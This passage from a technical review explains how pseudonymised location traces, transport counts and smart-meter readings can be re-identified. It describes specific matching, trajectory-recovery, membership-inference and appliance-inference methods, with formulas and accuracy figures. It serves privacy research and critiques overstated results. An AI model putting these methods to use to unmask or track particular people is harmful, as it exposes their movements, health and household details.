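If Ana shares her known details with one other person, neither of them counts as unique, but an attacker who guesses between them will be right half the time. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) uses a score called correctness, which accounts for this. Each person scores one divided by the number of people with the same known details, including them, and correctness is the average of these scores. In a file of six people, where two are unique and the other four share the same details, uniqueness is 2/6, or 33%, and correctness is (1 + 1 + 4 × ¼)/6, or 50%.

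The share of people identified correctly falls as the dataset grows, much faster for some techniques than for others, so a good result on a few hundred people may not carry over to a city. Rocher and his co-authors model this decline with a curve that has two adjustable numbers. Entropy measures how much the known details reveal on average, and tail complexity measures how unevenly that information is spread, with many people sharing common details and a few having rare ones. Someone who has tested a technique on two or more small groups can fit the curve and estimate its accuracy on a larger one. If a technique identifies 99% of people correctly in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the forecast for 10,000 is about 21%.

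The researchers checked the method against 476 measured curves. The table gives the typical forecast error (root mean square), in percentage points, for tests of different sizes.

| Size of the test | Fixed details, such as age and sex | A few points from a long record | Machine-learning matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the population | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| One hundredth | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| One thousandth | 29 | 33 | 23 |

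When the test sample is one thousandth of the population, the forecasts are not much better than random guesses, which miss by 29 to 35 points. Rocher and his co-authors nevertheless extrapolate from a test on a million faces to all 7.53 billion people alive, more than 7,000 times as many, and conclude that one face recognition system would correctly identify 62% of them from a single photograph. The table gives little reason to trust that number. A forecast for a city of a million from a test on 100,000 residents is much safer.

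In 2019, the same three researchers published a method for estimating whether a match in a sample of demographic records, such as census rows, would still be unique in the whole population. That method needs a sample of the records, but the 2025 curve needs only reported success rates, so outsiders can apply the curve to a system without seeing its data.

Re-identification risk can increase as a dataset grows. Hospitals can match patients without exchanging names by comparing tokens, which are codes computed from personal details. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* tested tokens shared alongside de-identified demographic data from three American states. For most types of token, the re-identification rate stayed below 1% in populations of up to 5 million but rose sharply as populations approached 25 million. Each result is the average of 20 trials,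 which varied little, so chance does not explain the rise.

### How clues combine

Four points can narrow a search greatly because their effects multiply. Suppose an attacker is looking for Ana in a pseudonymised travel file covering her whole city of a million people, and knows four things about her. She lives in a district with 1 in 200 of the residents, works in one with 1 in 100 of the jobs, travels early in the morning, as 1 in 50 people do, and stops at the hospital every week, as 1 in 100 do. Each clue reduces the number of strangers who fit by chance.

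| Clue added | Share of the remaining strangers who fit | Strangers left, on average | Chance that no stranger is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home district | 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 0% |
| Work district | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0% |
| Early travel | 1 in 50 | 1 | 37% |
| Weekly hospital stop | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Weekly hospital stop, if the remaining strangers are hospital shift workers | 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 61% |

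After three clues, an average of one stranger still matches, and the attacker can't tell that person from Ana. Adding the hospital stop lowers the average to 0.01, which appears to be enough to identify her.

The last row shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the college where Ana teaches is next to the hospital. The people who travel to that district early in the morning are then mostly nurses, porters and cleaners starting a shift, and half of these travellers use the hospital stop every week. Weekly use of that stop rules out 99% of the city but only half of the remaining candidates. This leaves an expected 0.5 strangers, 50 times as many as the simple multiplication gave. An attacker who trusts the simple multiplication would put the chance that nobody else fits at 99%, when it is 61%.

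The correct rule is to multiply by the share of people who fit the new clue *among those who already fit the earlier ones*:

strangers left = N × P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

The simple version replaces each of these shares with the share in the whole city, which works if the clues are independent. Home and work districts usually aren't, since many people work near home, so 1 in 100 is probably too low for the work district as well.

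Information theorists measure clues in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. A popular rule of thumb is that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Ana's first three clues are worth about 20 bits in total, and the hospital stop adds 6.6 bits in the simple case but only 1 bit among shift workers. Rocher and colleagues show that the rule can fail when the bits are spread unevenly across people, even if the average, called entropy, is high enough. With 40 bits of entropy, their model identifies 99% of the world's population if the tail complexity is 0 but only 45% if it is 1.

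Some clues are nearly independent, such as place and time in phone data. When Farzanehfar and his co-authors randomly re-paired the places and hours in each person's phone records, uniqueness hardly changed. When they instead made all places or all hours equally popular, their simulation overestimated uniqueness. An attacker can therefore treat place and time as nearly separate clues, but must still account for some places and hours being more popular than others.

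### Matching two files without an answer key

A company that holds a second file on the same population has far more than four data points per person. In *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2017) used one week of records from Singapore in 2011, covering 2.8 million phone users and 3.3 million transit cards. Both files were pseudonymised, so a match would link a person's records without, by itself, re-identifying the person.

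For each card, the software looked for phones that were nearby when the card tapped in or out. "Nearby" meant within 500 metres and ten minutes if the rider was walking to or from the station, and within 2 km and five minutes if the rider was on board. The software ruled out any phone that was ever impossibly far from the card at nearly the same moment, then picked the remaining phone with the most coincidences. The search took about 40 hours on a mid-range server.

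Nobody knew which phone really belonged to which card, so the researchers had to estimate how often the software was right. They reasoned that a match succeeds if no stranger has as many coincidences as the true owner. If a random stranger reaches that number with probability q, then among n phone users

chance of success = (1 − q)^n

With 2.8 million phones, matching succeeds only 6% of the time if q, the chance that a given stranger is mistaken for the right person, is one in a million, and 97% of the time if q is one in 100 million. Much of the earlier work tested a few thousand people. Samples that small rarely include such a stranger, so they make matching look easier than it is.

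Kondor and colleagues estimated a matching success rate of 16.8% for regular riders, who left 30 to 49 taps in the week, and 8% for all riders. Extrapolating from that single week, they estimated that the rate would reach 55% after four weeks for regular riders and about 95% after 11 weeks for riders with moderate phone use. The expected number of coincidences between the two files mattered most. If each file recorded people about once an hour, as phone apps easily can, one week would be enough for a 96% success rate.

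These estimates depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. They assume that every rider's phone is in the phone file, although the company that supplied the file had only a little over 45% of the market. They also assume that a person's two records never contradict each other. The method rules out any phone with a contradiction, so one wrong location would eliminate the rider's own phone. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because a better algorithm could improve on them, but the figures are lower bounds only if the locations are reliable.

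### Matching with an answer key

Wang and his co-authors tried to identify the owners of Shanghai phone records from one week in April 2016 by matching them to locations that 56,683 of the same people had sent to Weibo, a Chinese social network. They could check their matches because the Weibo app sent account numbers without encryption, so the phone company could see which account belonged to which phone. A company employee replaced the identities with codes before the researchers received the data, but kept the link between each pair of records.

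The team ran seven published matching algorithms. For each Weibo user, every algorithm ranked the phone records as possible matches. It scored 1 if the right record came first and less if that record came lower on a shortlist. Third place on a shortlist of ten, for example, would earn 0.8. An average score of 20% therefore means that the algorithm put the right record first for at most one person in five.

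None of the seven algorithms scored above about 20%, even for the Weibo users with the most records, although five exact points are enough to single out over 75% of people in the phone file. Algorithms that count coincidences, the principle behind the Singapore method, scored at most about 11%. The test was also easier than a real attack, because every Weibo user was certain to have a record in the phone file.

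One cause was that the two sources often gave different locations for the same person. More than 37% of Weibo locations were over 2 km from the phone company's location for the same person in the same hour. Only 30% of Weibo records fell in the same time slot as the phone record of the same place. Apps reuse old positions to save battery, satellite signals fail underground, and phones sometimes connect to a distant antenna. Some users also check in at places they have not visited, to win badges or compete with friends. The Singapore data should have fewer such errors, since a transit tap gives an exact place and time, but its phone records have the same weaknesses.

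The other cause was sparse data. The phone file held an average of 62 records per person, while the Weibo file held four, from fewer than two distinct places.

Wang and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that expects errors. It treats each Weibo location as a possibly outdated and imprecise copy of a phone location, and gives every phone record a probability of having produced it:

probability = sum over delays d of (chance of a delay of d hours) × (bell curve centred on the phone's location d hours earlier)

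The algorithm multiplies these probabilities over all of a user's Weibo locations. Where the phone record has a gap, the algorithm fills in the places the person visits most, adjusted for each place's popularity in the city. A contradiction lowers a candidate's score but no longer eliminates the candidate.

The same idea would change the search for Ana. Suppose there is a 70% chance that her own record shows the weekly hospital stop, because she sometimes gets a lift, and that 1% of strangers' records show it. If a record shows the stop, the odds that it is hers rise by a factor of 70 (0.70/0.01). If it doesn't, the odds fall to about 0.3 times what they were (0.30/0.99), so three good clues elsewhere can still make it a likely match. An attacker can score other kinds of record in the same way, such as a household's meter readings from two different weeks.

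The best version of the new algorithm, which also learned when phone use and app use tend to coincide, scored 41% for people with more than ten Weibo records and 77% for those with about ten distinct places. It had to be trained on known matches. With the settings learned from Weibo, it did only about as well on Dianping, a restaurant review service, as the best older algorithm. Allowing for errors in time helped more than allowing for errors in place, because people rarely stray far from their usual areas, but an app can report a position many hours late.

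Beyond ten records, adding more hardly improved the score, but adding more distinct places still did. A commuter who taps in and out at the same two stations all week leaves many records but few distinct places, so the fare file may be harder to match than its size suggests. Ana, who travels to a college, a hospital and other places during the week, is easier to find.

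## Experiments on transport counts

The matching attacks in Singapore and Shanghai started from files with separate records for each person. Many phone and transport companies share only counts, such as 40 people near Mill Lane between 06:30 and 07:00, and treat them as anonymous. Researchers have attacked such counts in two ways. In trajectory recovery, the attacker tries to rebuild everyone's path from the counts. In membership inference, the attacker already knows some of Ana's movements and tries to work out whether the counts include her. Recovery would do more harm if it worked, but there is much stronger evidence that membership inference works.

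### Rebuilding paths from counts

In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017), Xu, Tu and colleagues started with the number of phones connected to each mast in each half-hour. Their software represents each phone as a dot, so a mast with 12 phones gets 12 identical dots. A file covering N people has N dots in every half-hour, which the software has to join into N paths. At each step, it assigns a penalty to every possible link between a path and a dot. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total penalty.

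Between midnight and 6 am, the cost is the distance from the path's last position, because most people are asleep. In Xu's two datasets, 62% and 88% of people used a single mast all night. During the day, the software assumes that people keep moving as they were:

expected next position = current position + (current position − previous position)

The cost is then the distance between the expected position and the dot. Suppose Ana cycles east along a river path while a man cycles west. In the last half-hour she went from 0 km to 5 km, and he went from 15 km to 10 km. The next counts show one person at 5 km and one at 10 km. The software predicts that Ana is at 10 km and the man at 5 km, so the correct pairing has a total cost of 0 km and the wrong one 10 km. The night rule would have chosen the wrong pairing, because it would have left both of them where they were.

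This produces N separate paths for each day. To join Monday's paths to Tuesday's, the software compares how each path divides its time between masts, using entropy (H), which measures how spread out the time is:

cost = H(both days together) − ½ [H(Monday) + H(Tuesday)]

If a Monday path is split equally between two masts, its entropy is 1 bit. Pairing it with a Tuesday path split equally between the same two masts gives a score of 1 − 1 = 0. Pairing it with a path split equally between two other masts gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the software picks the first pair for its lower score.

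Xu and colleagues tested path recovery on one week of data from 100,000 customers of a Chinese phone network and two weeks from 15,500 users of a phone app. The recovered paths gave the right position in 73% of half-hours for the phone network and 91% for the app. An attacker who knew someone's two most visited places, such as home and work, could single out one recovered path in over 95% of cases.

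These scores overstate the attack's accuracy. The app users spent 76% of their time at a single mast, so a guess that they never moved could also score well. The network file averaged 261 records per person over 336 half-hours, so at least a fifth of the half-hours were empty. The researchers filled these gaps by assuming straight-line movement, which is also what the daytime rule predicts. They also used the true records to pair each recovered path with the real path most like it, which an attacker can't do.

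When the researchers counted people by city district instead of by mast area, the accuracy of the recovered paths rose from 73% to 89%, because a district is easier to guess than a mast area. But the paths also became more alike, and the two most visited places singled out only 62% of them.

### A replication on public data

Other researchers couldn't check these results, because the datasets were private and the paper gave few details of the software. D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rewrote the attack and ran it on public data. On GPS traces from Beijing, the original method got at most 41% of positions right. Their improved version, which learned common routes as it ran and compared each new day with the previous three, reached 54% in Beijing and 32% on taxis in Porto. They concluded that the original figures were exaggerated and depended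 on unusually suitable data.

Their samples were small, with 37 to 43 people in Beijing and 197 taxis in Porto, which should have made the attack easier. When Xu and colleagues ran their attack on random subsets of the phone network's customers, accuracy fell from about 99% with 1,000 people to about 50% with 100,000, because a larger crowd offers more ways to pair dots wrongly. That 50% conflicts with their headline figure of 73% for the same number of people. D'Silva and colleagues suggest that small samples make the scores noisy, and with 37 people, each person accounts for 2.7 percentage points. But noise alone could have raised the scores as easily as lowered them.

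The nature of the data is a better explanation. The Beijing volunteers recorded their movements at different times between 2007 and 2012, so few of the traces overlapped. The researchers moved traces closer together, merged some, gave everyone the same starting time and kept about a week, which may have disrupted the daily rhythm that the attack relies on. Taxis never had such a rhythm, since they go where passengers send them, and about 18% of the Porto trips started at night. The replication therefore shows that the attack doesn't carry over to irregular or patchy data, but not how well it works on a phone company's full records.

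The attack also needs counts that cover the same people in every time slot. Phone network counts nearly meet this requirement, but a fare gate records passengers only when they tap, so Ana is missing from the counts between trips and overnight. Neither team tested the attack on fare gate counts.

A company could also publish trips without a code linking those made by the same traveller. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that groups such trips by traveller, using only the trips and some assumptions about city residents' daily routines.

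### Testing whether the counts include one person

Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, turned membership inference into a classification problem. Their attacker knows the movements of Ana and some other passengers, and uses them to build 400 practice groups, half of which include Ana. For each group, the attacker works out the hourly counts at every station and summarises each station's week of counts with seven statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the groups with Ana from those without her, then runs it on the published counts.

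The researchers tested this on the 10,000 most used Oyster cards in London in March 2010. The attacker knew a week of journeys for 1,100 of them, including the target. The attack's AUC was 0.83 for groups of 100 passengers, but close to 0.5 for groups of 500 or 1,000.

When the attacker instead had earlier counts for the same groups and knew whether the target was in each one, the AUC was 0.99 even for groups of 9,500. The classifier only had to recognise a group whose membership the attacker already knew, which makes this result less alarming. When the groups changed, the AUC for groups of 1,000 was again close to 0.5.

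Passengers with regular habits were easier to detect. For unchanged groups of 1,000 passengers, the AUC was 0.97 with Monday's counts and 0.80 with Saturday's. San Francisco taxis were much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.57 for unchanged groups of 500.

Few attackers have the journeys of 1,100 other people, and Guan and colleagues note that companies have dismissed the threat for this reason. Their own attack needs only some of the target's visits, because it simulates thousands of other people from the published counts. The counts show how busy each place and each hour is and, once divided by the size of the group, how many visits the average person makes. The software feeds these figures into a version of the simulation that Farzanehfar and his co-authors built to study uniqueness. If the publisher has added noise, which makes quiet places look busier than they are, the software corrects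 for it before running the simulation.

The attacker then builds pairs of practice groups that are identical except that one includes Ana and the other has a synthetic person in her place. Both groups get the same random noise, so the classifier learns how Ana's presence changes the counts. In a test on counts with moderately strong noise, this pairing raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.83.

Guan and colleagues tested the attack on call records from a Latin American city and on geotagged tweets from Milan, using groups of 1,000 people. On raw counts the AUC was at least 0.99 in both. When they added noise that protects a single visit at ε = 1, it stayed above 0.9. For the call records, they also tried adding the same noise and then hiding every count of 1 or less, and an attacker who knew a random 10% of the target's visits still reached an AUC of 0.84.

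The AUC overstates what one attacker could do with one release, because a real attacker must also choose a cut-off using only synthetic groups. On the Milan tweets with ε = 1 noise, the attack was right only 59% of the time, compared with 91% on the call records.

The attacker also needs to know when the target was at each place. When Guan and colleagues gave the attacker only the places, such as home and work, the AUC fell below 0.6. The attack would therefore fail for someone who has only Ana's address and employer, but it might still work for the colleague who saw her at Mill Lane at 06:40.

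### Why noise on single visits fails

These results don't contradict the proven limit on membership inference, because the guarantee for one visit weakens as visits add up.

Suppose a city adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to each count, and an attacker knows everyone's movements, including Ana's, but not whether the data include her. The attacker adds up the published counts for the n places and hours that Ana visited, then subtracts the number of other people counted there. The result averages n if Ana is in the data and 0 if she is not. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √(2n), which grows more slowly than n, so the two cases become easier to tell apart with every visit. The attacker can conclude that Ana is in the data if the result is above n/2.

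| Visits by Ana | Standard deviation of the noise | Correct guesses | Limit from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 70% | 73% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The attack stays within the proven limit in every row. A real attacker doesn't know how many other people were at each place, and that uncertainty acts as extra noise that grows with the crowd. On raw call records, the AUC of the synthetic attack fell from 0.999 for groups of 1,000 to 0.977 for groups of 3,000. Guan and colleagues tested no larger groups, so the results for 1,000 people don't show how well the attack would work on counts that cover a whole city.

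Liu, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks*, found that the neural networks in earlier studies had learned only to add up the counts, as in the example above. With Laplace noise, an attack works better if it assesses each count separately and then adds up the results, so that one extreme noise value can't outweigh the rest. Networks could learn this rule too, but they needed much more training data. The earlier studies therefore probably understated the risk.

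### What stronger protection costs

Many publishers hide small counts instead of adding noise, which removes some information. If they hide nothing, even a zero is revealing. If Ana was at Mill Lane at 06:41 and the count for that hour is zero, the data can't include her. Guan and colleagues replaced small counts with zeros and measured how often the synthetic attack was right, compared with 50% for guessing.

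| Counts replaced with zero | Call records | Milan tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 88% | 70% |
| 1 and 2 | 83% | 63% |
| 1 to 3 | 69% | 55% |
| 1 to 4 | 60% | 51% |
| 1 to 5 | 53% | 50% |

Hiding counts of up to 5 stopped the attack, but it also removed 99% of the nonzero counts. Almost every count was tiny because the data covered only 1,000 people spread over hundreds of masts and 720 hours.

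Noise that protects everything a person does in a day also worked, cutting the attack's AUC to below 0.55 at ε = 1 or less. Protecting a whole week takes more noise. One London passenger had 207 entries in a week, so Pyrgelis and colleagues needed noise of scale 207 at ε = 1. The average error was about 80 times the size of the counts, even for groups of 9,500 people. Compressing each station's week into 25 numbers before adding noise reduced the average error to 70%, which is still too much for most planning.

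Noise distorts totals over longer periods much less. *CityOS* (2026) used data on 29.2 million Hangzhou metro trips to test a system in which each passenger's device has a privacy budget and stops reporting trips when the budget runs out. With about 1,140 trips for each pair of stations in each period, the error from noise was about 0.25%. Hourly totals averaged about nine trips and had an error of 32%, even with an unlimited budget. Planners can therefore get accurate weekly flows between stations while protecting passengers' privacy, but not accurate hourly flows.

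### When presence reveals something

Finding Ana in a dataset harms her by itself only if the people in it share something sensitive, as in the dialysis trial but not among all the city's tram riders. Pyrgelis and colleagues give the example of counts that track Alzheimer's patients, and counts of journeys made with disabled passengers' passes would also be sensitive. So would a dataset that covers only one clinic or one night, because anyone in it must have been there. Finding Ana can also be a first step towards working out where she went, since an attacker who wants to do that from counts needs to know that they include her.

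All these experiments put the target in the data half of the time, which makes the attack look more precise than it would be if targets were rare. Suppose a hospital publishes travel counts for 1,000 patients in Ana's city of a million, and an attack is right 99% of the time for patients and non-patients alike. If it identified a random resident as a patient, it would be correct only about 9% of the time. The attack is therefore poorly suited to searching a city for patients, but it can work well for confirming a strong suspicion about one person.

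### Models trained on journeys

Instead of publishing counts, a city could also share an AI model trained on journeys. Some of these models predict where a person will go next. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) tested whether such models memorise the people in their training data. They compared the probability the model gave each training path with the probabilities it gave similar paths that were not in the training data. If the training path's probability is much higher, the model has probably memorised it.

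In some settings, up to 85% of the training paths showed strong signs of memorisation. People with regular routines were the most exposed. The researchers also simulated an attacker who repeatedly gives the model the start of a path and lets it predict the rest. The attacker needed fewer attempts to recover the paths with the highest memorisation scores. An attacker who knows where Ana works might be able to get a model to predict her hospital stop.

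The 85% figure may not apply to a model a city would use. The researchers trained each model on only 2,000 three-day paths, and a model trained on millions would probably memorise a smaller share of them. One dataset also had more than 30,000 locations, so many of the comparison paths must have gone through places that were rare or absent in the training data. The model would assign those paths a low probability even if it had memorised none of the training paths.

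Other models generate synthetic journeys, which companies can share in place of real ones. Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, ran membership attacks on four of these models. The AUC was 0.70 for one model and about 0.5 for the other three. The attacker had full access to each model's internals, which someone who received only the synthetic journeys would not have. But the researchers tried only one kind of attack on each model, so a score of 0.5 doesn't show that a model is safe. In the work on noisy counts, a better attack succeeded where an earlier one had failed.

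## Experiments on electricity and gas readings

Ana's electricity meter covers the hours at home that her fare records miss. Each reading is the total electricity used by everything in her home since the previous reading. An attacker can use a series of readings to infer what the residents do and who they are, or to link records of one home that a company has filed under different codes. Energy companies often change each home's code every week to prevent this linking, but neural networks can now link many of the records anyway.

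### Splitting the total into appliances

The engineer George Hart described the basic method, non-intrusive load monitoring, in 1992. It identifies appliances from sudden steps in the home's total power, so it needs no sensor on each one. Suppose a meter reports every second, and Ana's fridge and internet router together draw a steady 100 W. Just after six the total jumps by 2,000 W, and three minutes later it falls by the same amount. The software groups steps of similar size, pairs each rise with its fall, and compares the pairs with known appliances. This pair probably comes from a kettle. A 1,000 W pair lasting three minutes suggests a toaster, and a 1,100 W pair lasting six minutes suggests a hairdryer.

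The method works poorly when two appliances draw similar power or when one changes its power gradually. Newer systems use a neural network trained on data from homes where a separate sensor measured each appliance, so it learns how a washing machine's power use changes during a cycle as well as how much power it draws. According to *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (2026), these networks are more accurate than the older signal-processing methods. Most of this research uses either thousands of readings a second or one reading every few seconds or minutes.

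Beckel (2016), in *Scalable and Personalized Energy Efficiency Services with Smart Meter Data*, recorded the electricity use of six Swiss homes once a second for eight months, with separate sensors on 47 appliances. An improved version of an existing algorithm recognised some typical appliances more than 90% of the time, but only after a training period, which Beckel considered an obstacle to practical use. Six homes are also too few to show how well the attack would work across a city.

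### Who is home, and who lives there

Detecting whether anyone is home is easier because the software doesn't need to identify individual appliances. A fridge and a router keep running in an empty home, while people cause irregular peaks. Software can learn the level and variability of a home's load while everyone sleeps, then label similar daytime periods as probably empty. It will miss a resident who is reading or ill in bed, and a dishwasher on a timer will make an empty home look occupied.

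To estimate who lives in a home from its meter readings, researchers train a classifier on households that have answered a survey. In *Revealing household characteristics from smart meter data*, Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues (2014) used half-hourly readings from 4,232 Irish households over a year and a half. Their system estimated the residents' socio-economic status and traits of the building and appliances. It was right more than 70% of the time for many traits and more than 80% for some.

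Those percentages mean little without the base rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In a newer study, *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a year of readings from 1,208 suburban Austrian homes, then tested them on single weeks. The swimming pool classifier was right 81% of the time, but 73% of the homes had no pool, so always answering "no pool" would have been right 73% of the time. The classifier was still informative, since 63% of the homes it flagged had a pool, compared with 27% of all homes.

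To allow for base rates, Radovanovic and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. They count anything from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. They scored the earlier Irish results at 0.34 for identifying family homes, 0.20 for the type of house and 0.18 for large homes. Their own best scores were about 0.65. For family homes, those with more than two residents, they scored 0.57. Nearly half of the homes were family homes, so this score corresponds to being right almost 80% of the time, against 51% for always guessing the more common answer.

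Some of the improvement may not be real. Each home supplied 52 weekly records, and the paper's description of its method doesn't specify whether the researchers kept each home's weeks together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifier could have matched a test week to the same home's training weeks and repeated that home's survey answers. The two countries' homes also differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

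Income seems harder to infer than other social traits. *Rethinking the privacy of the smart grid*, another study of Irish households, predicted household size, social class and employment status more accurately than income. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Unemployment Using the Smart Metering Infrastructure* concentrates on people who live alone, whose meter records reflect only their own habits. Such a model could misclassify someone who teaches in the evenings and is at home on many weekday afternoons, because their meter readings would look much like those of someone out of work.

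Organisations have found uses for these guesses anyway. Anderson, Lin and colleagues suggested that load patterns could supply some of the small-area statistics that Britain takes from its census. Errors about individual homes would partly cancel out in those statistics. Oracle's *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Household Size* describes a model for utilities that also predicts which households are enrolled in LIHEAP, an American programme that helps people on low incomes with energy bills. Errors in those predictions affect particular households. Oracle gives three examples of homes whose size the model predicted correctly, but these don't show how often it is wrong.

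### How often the meter reports

Ana's kettle, toaster, hairdryer, fridge and router used 0.31 kWh between 06:00 and 06:30. A 520 W heater running for the whole half-hour alongside the same fridge and router would have produced the same reading. Readings over longer intervals reveal less about which appliances were used.

| Interval | What the record would show of Ana's Monday |
|---|---|
| One second | Kettle, toaster and hairdryer, each with its time |
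| Half an hour | Activity from 06:00, then a load like an empty home's from 06:30 |
| One hour | Activity between 06:00 and 07:00, then the same quiet morning |
| One day | A total, perhaps lower than Tuesday's |
| One month | Nothing about Monday |

Half-hourly readings are too coarse to detect most appliances. Radovanovic and colleagues cite an earlier study that started with readings taken every three seconds and found that 15-minute intervals hid the use of most appliances, apart from lighting. But half-hourly readings still show when Ana goes out, and low use on three mornings a week could point to her dialysis.

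Household traits can still be inferred from readings at much longer intervals. Radovanovic and colleagues added up the Austrian readings over 11 intervals, from 15 minutes to a week. Scores hardly changed between 15 minutes and an hour; the score for family homes, for example, fell only from 0.57 to 0.54. Scores dropped between two hours and a day, then levelled off. With longer intervals, the scores for heat pumps, flats and large homes fell from about 0.65 to roughly 0.36, still well above what guessing would achieve. The size of a home affects its lowest load all year round, so even readings at long intervals reveal it. A pool pump's pattern occurs within the day, so long intervals hide it.

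The coarsest data in these tests was one total a week. A monthly total can't show a routine, but it can show unusually high consumption, which police in Sacramento, California, used to look for cannabis growers. Monthly totals also appear on bills next to customers' names, so they can help an attacker who has detailed readings without names work out whose they are.

### A few readings single out a home

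Meter readings can also identify a home. In *Unique in the Smart Grid*, Voyez, Allard and colleagues (2022) measured how often homes had unique readings in a year of French data, with half-hourly readings from about 2.5 million homes and daily readings from about 25 million. They used runs of consecutive readings rather than random points. Almost no home was unique on one reading, but five half-hourly readings, covering two and a half hours, singled out over 90% of homes, as did three daily readings in the larger dataset.

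Longer intervals therefore hide Ana's routine but not which record is hers. Daily totals are larger numbers with more possible values, so each one narrows the search more. Rounding protected homes more in the half-hourly data. When the researchers rounded those readings to the nearest kilowatt, seven in a row singled out only about 0.5% of homes, or 12,500. But most readings lie between 500 and 1,500 W, so the rounding also removed most of the information. A week of daily totals rounded to the nearest kilowatt-hour still singled out about 40% of the 25 million homes.

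To exploit this, an attacker needs a few of the target's exact readings. Those most likely to have them are energy suppliers, makers of smart plugs and anyone who gets into a customer's online account. Publishers of open data judge this risk differently. *Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (2026) combines meter readings with survey answers on income, education and employment. It rates the chance of tracing them to a household as "extremely low" and says that nobody can trace its household codes to real people, but the claim about codes doesn't cover someone who already has some of the readings. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) cuts short the records of buildings with new solar panels, because an installation date visible in the readings could identify the building.

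### Joining the weeks

If a home's meter readings are stored under the same code for a year, an attacker who links that code to the home gets a year of readings. Changing the code every week limits the attacker to seven days of readings, and the industry has argued that weekly changes, combined with less frequent readings, make the data anonymous. Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024), in *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust*, tested whether software could find the same home under the next week's code.

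The data were hourly readings from customers of EDF, a British energy supplier. They covered 49 weeks of electricity and gas use for 5,139 homes, and two consecutive weeks of electricity use for another 62,170. An embedding model trained on the first 40 weeks of the smaller group turns a week of 168 hourly readings into 32 numbers, which serve as the home's fingerprint.

Each training example compares three weekly records. Two come from the same home in different weeks, and the third comes from another home whose fingerprint is currently the most similar. The training penalty is

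penalty = max(0, distance to own other week − distance to the stranger + 1)

If the fingerprints of a home's two weeks are 0.6 apart and the stranger's is 0.9 away, the penalty is 0.7. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, and the attacker then links each record to the nearest fingerprint from the other week. Earlier attacks relied largely on features that researchers chose by hand, but with this method nobody has to decide in advance whether bedtimes or breakfasts matter.

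Among the 5,139 homes, the best model picked the right record 54.5% of the time from electricity readings alone, and the correct home was among the ten nearest 81.9% of the time. On the same data, the best earlier method picked the right record 14.7% of the time, and comparing the raw readings directly did so 5.2% of the time. A larger model that also used gas readings picked the right record 73.4% of the time.

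The 54.5% comes from a model trained on 40 weeks of data from the same homes under constant codes, which weekly recoding is supposed to keep from an attacker. Cretu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 5,139 homes outside the training data, and the model still got 52.2% right. An attacker could train a model on other homes, perhaps from a public dataset, and apply it to the recoded file.

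Changing the codes less often helps the attacker. With four weeks under each code, the model linked 84% of homes from electricity readings. Rounding the readings to two significant digits made almost no difference, but rounding to one digit cut the success rate to 30.0%. With gas readings included, the success rate after one-digit rounding was still 66.9%.

### From one week to a month

To rebuild four weeks, the attacker has to make three correct joins. If the joins are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of making all three is the cube of the chance of making one.

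| Test | One join | Three joins |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, 5,139 homes | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| New attack, homes seen in training | 54.5% | 16% |
| New attack, homes never seen | 52.2% | 14% |
| New attack, 67,309 homes | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| New attack with gas, 5,139 homes | 73.4% | 40% |

Cretu and colleagues compare their 16% with the 5% risk that the United Nations data centre accepts. The same calculation puts the result for 67,309 homes below that limit. It cubes the average chance of a correct join, which assumes that the joins are independent. They probably are not, because a home with regular habits is easy to link every week. If half the homes linked correctly 90% of the time and the other half 19%, the average would still be 54.5%, but the chance of three correct joins would be 37%. Cubing the average therefore probably understates how many homes are exposed, and the homes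 at risk are those with the steadiest routines.

Accuracy fell by about six points each time the number of homes doubled, so the size of the file matters more than Cretu and colleagues suggest. They say the decline slows after 10,000 homes, because accuracy fell by 20.3 points between 1,000 and 10,000 homes but only 6.4 points between 10,000 and 20,000. The first range covers 3.3 doublings, though, and the second covers one. At six points per doubling, a single join would be about 13% accurate in a city of 400,000 homes. The decline should slow at some point, and the forecasting method that Rocher and colleagues developed is typically off by 10 points when extrapolating this far, so the accuracy for a whole city remains unknown.

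An attacker can also drop doubtful matches, where the nearest fingerprint is not much closer than the second nearest. With gas included, a cut-off that accepted only 5% of the wrong matches kept 63.3% of the right ones. The paper gives this as 39.8% of homes, but 63.3% of the 73.4% of homes matched correctly is 46.5%. The attacker would also keep wrong matches for 1.3% of homes, so about 97% of the kept matches would be right.

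### Attaching a name

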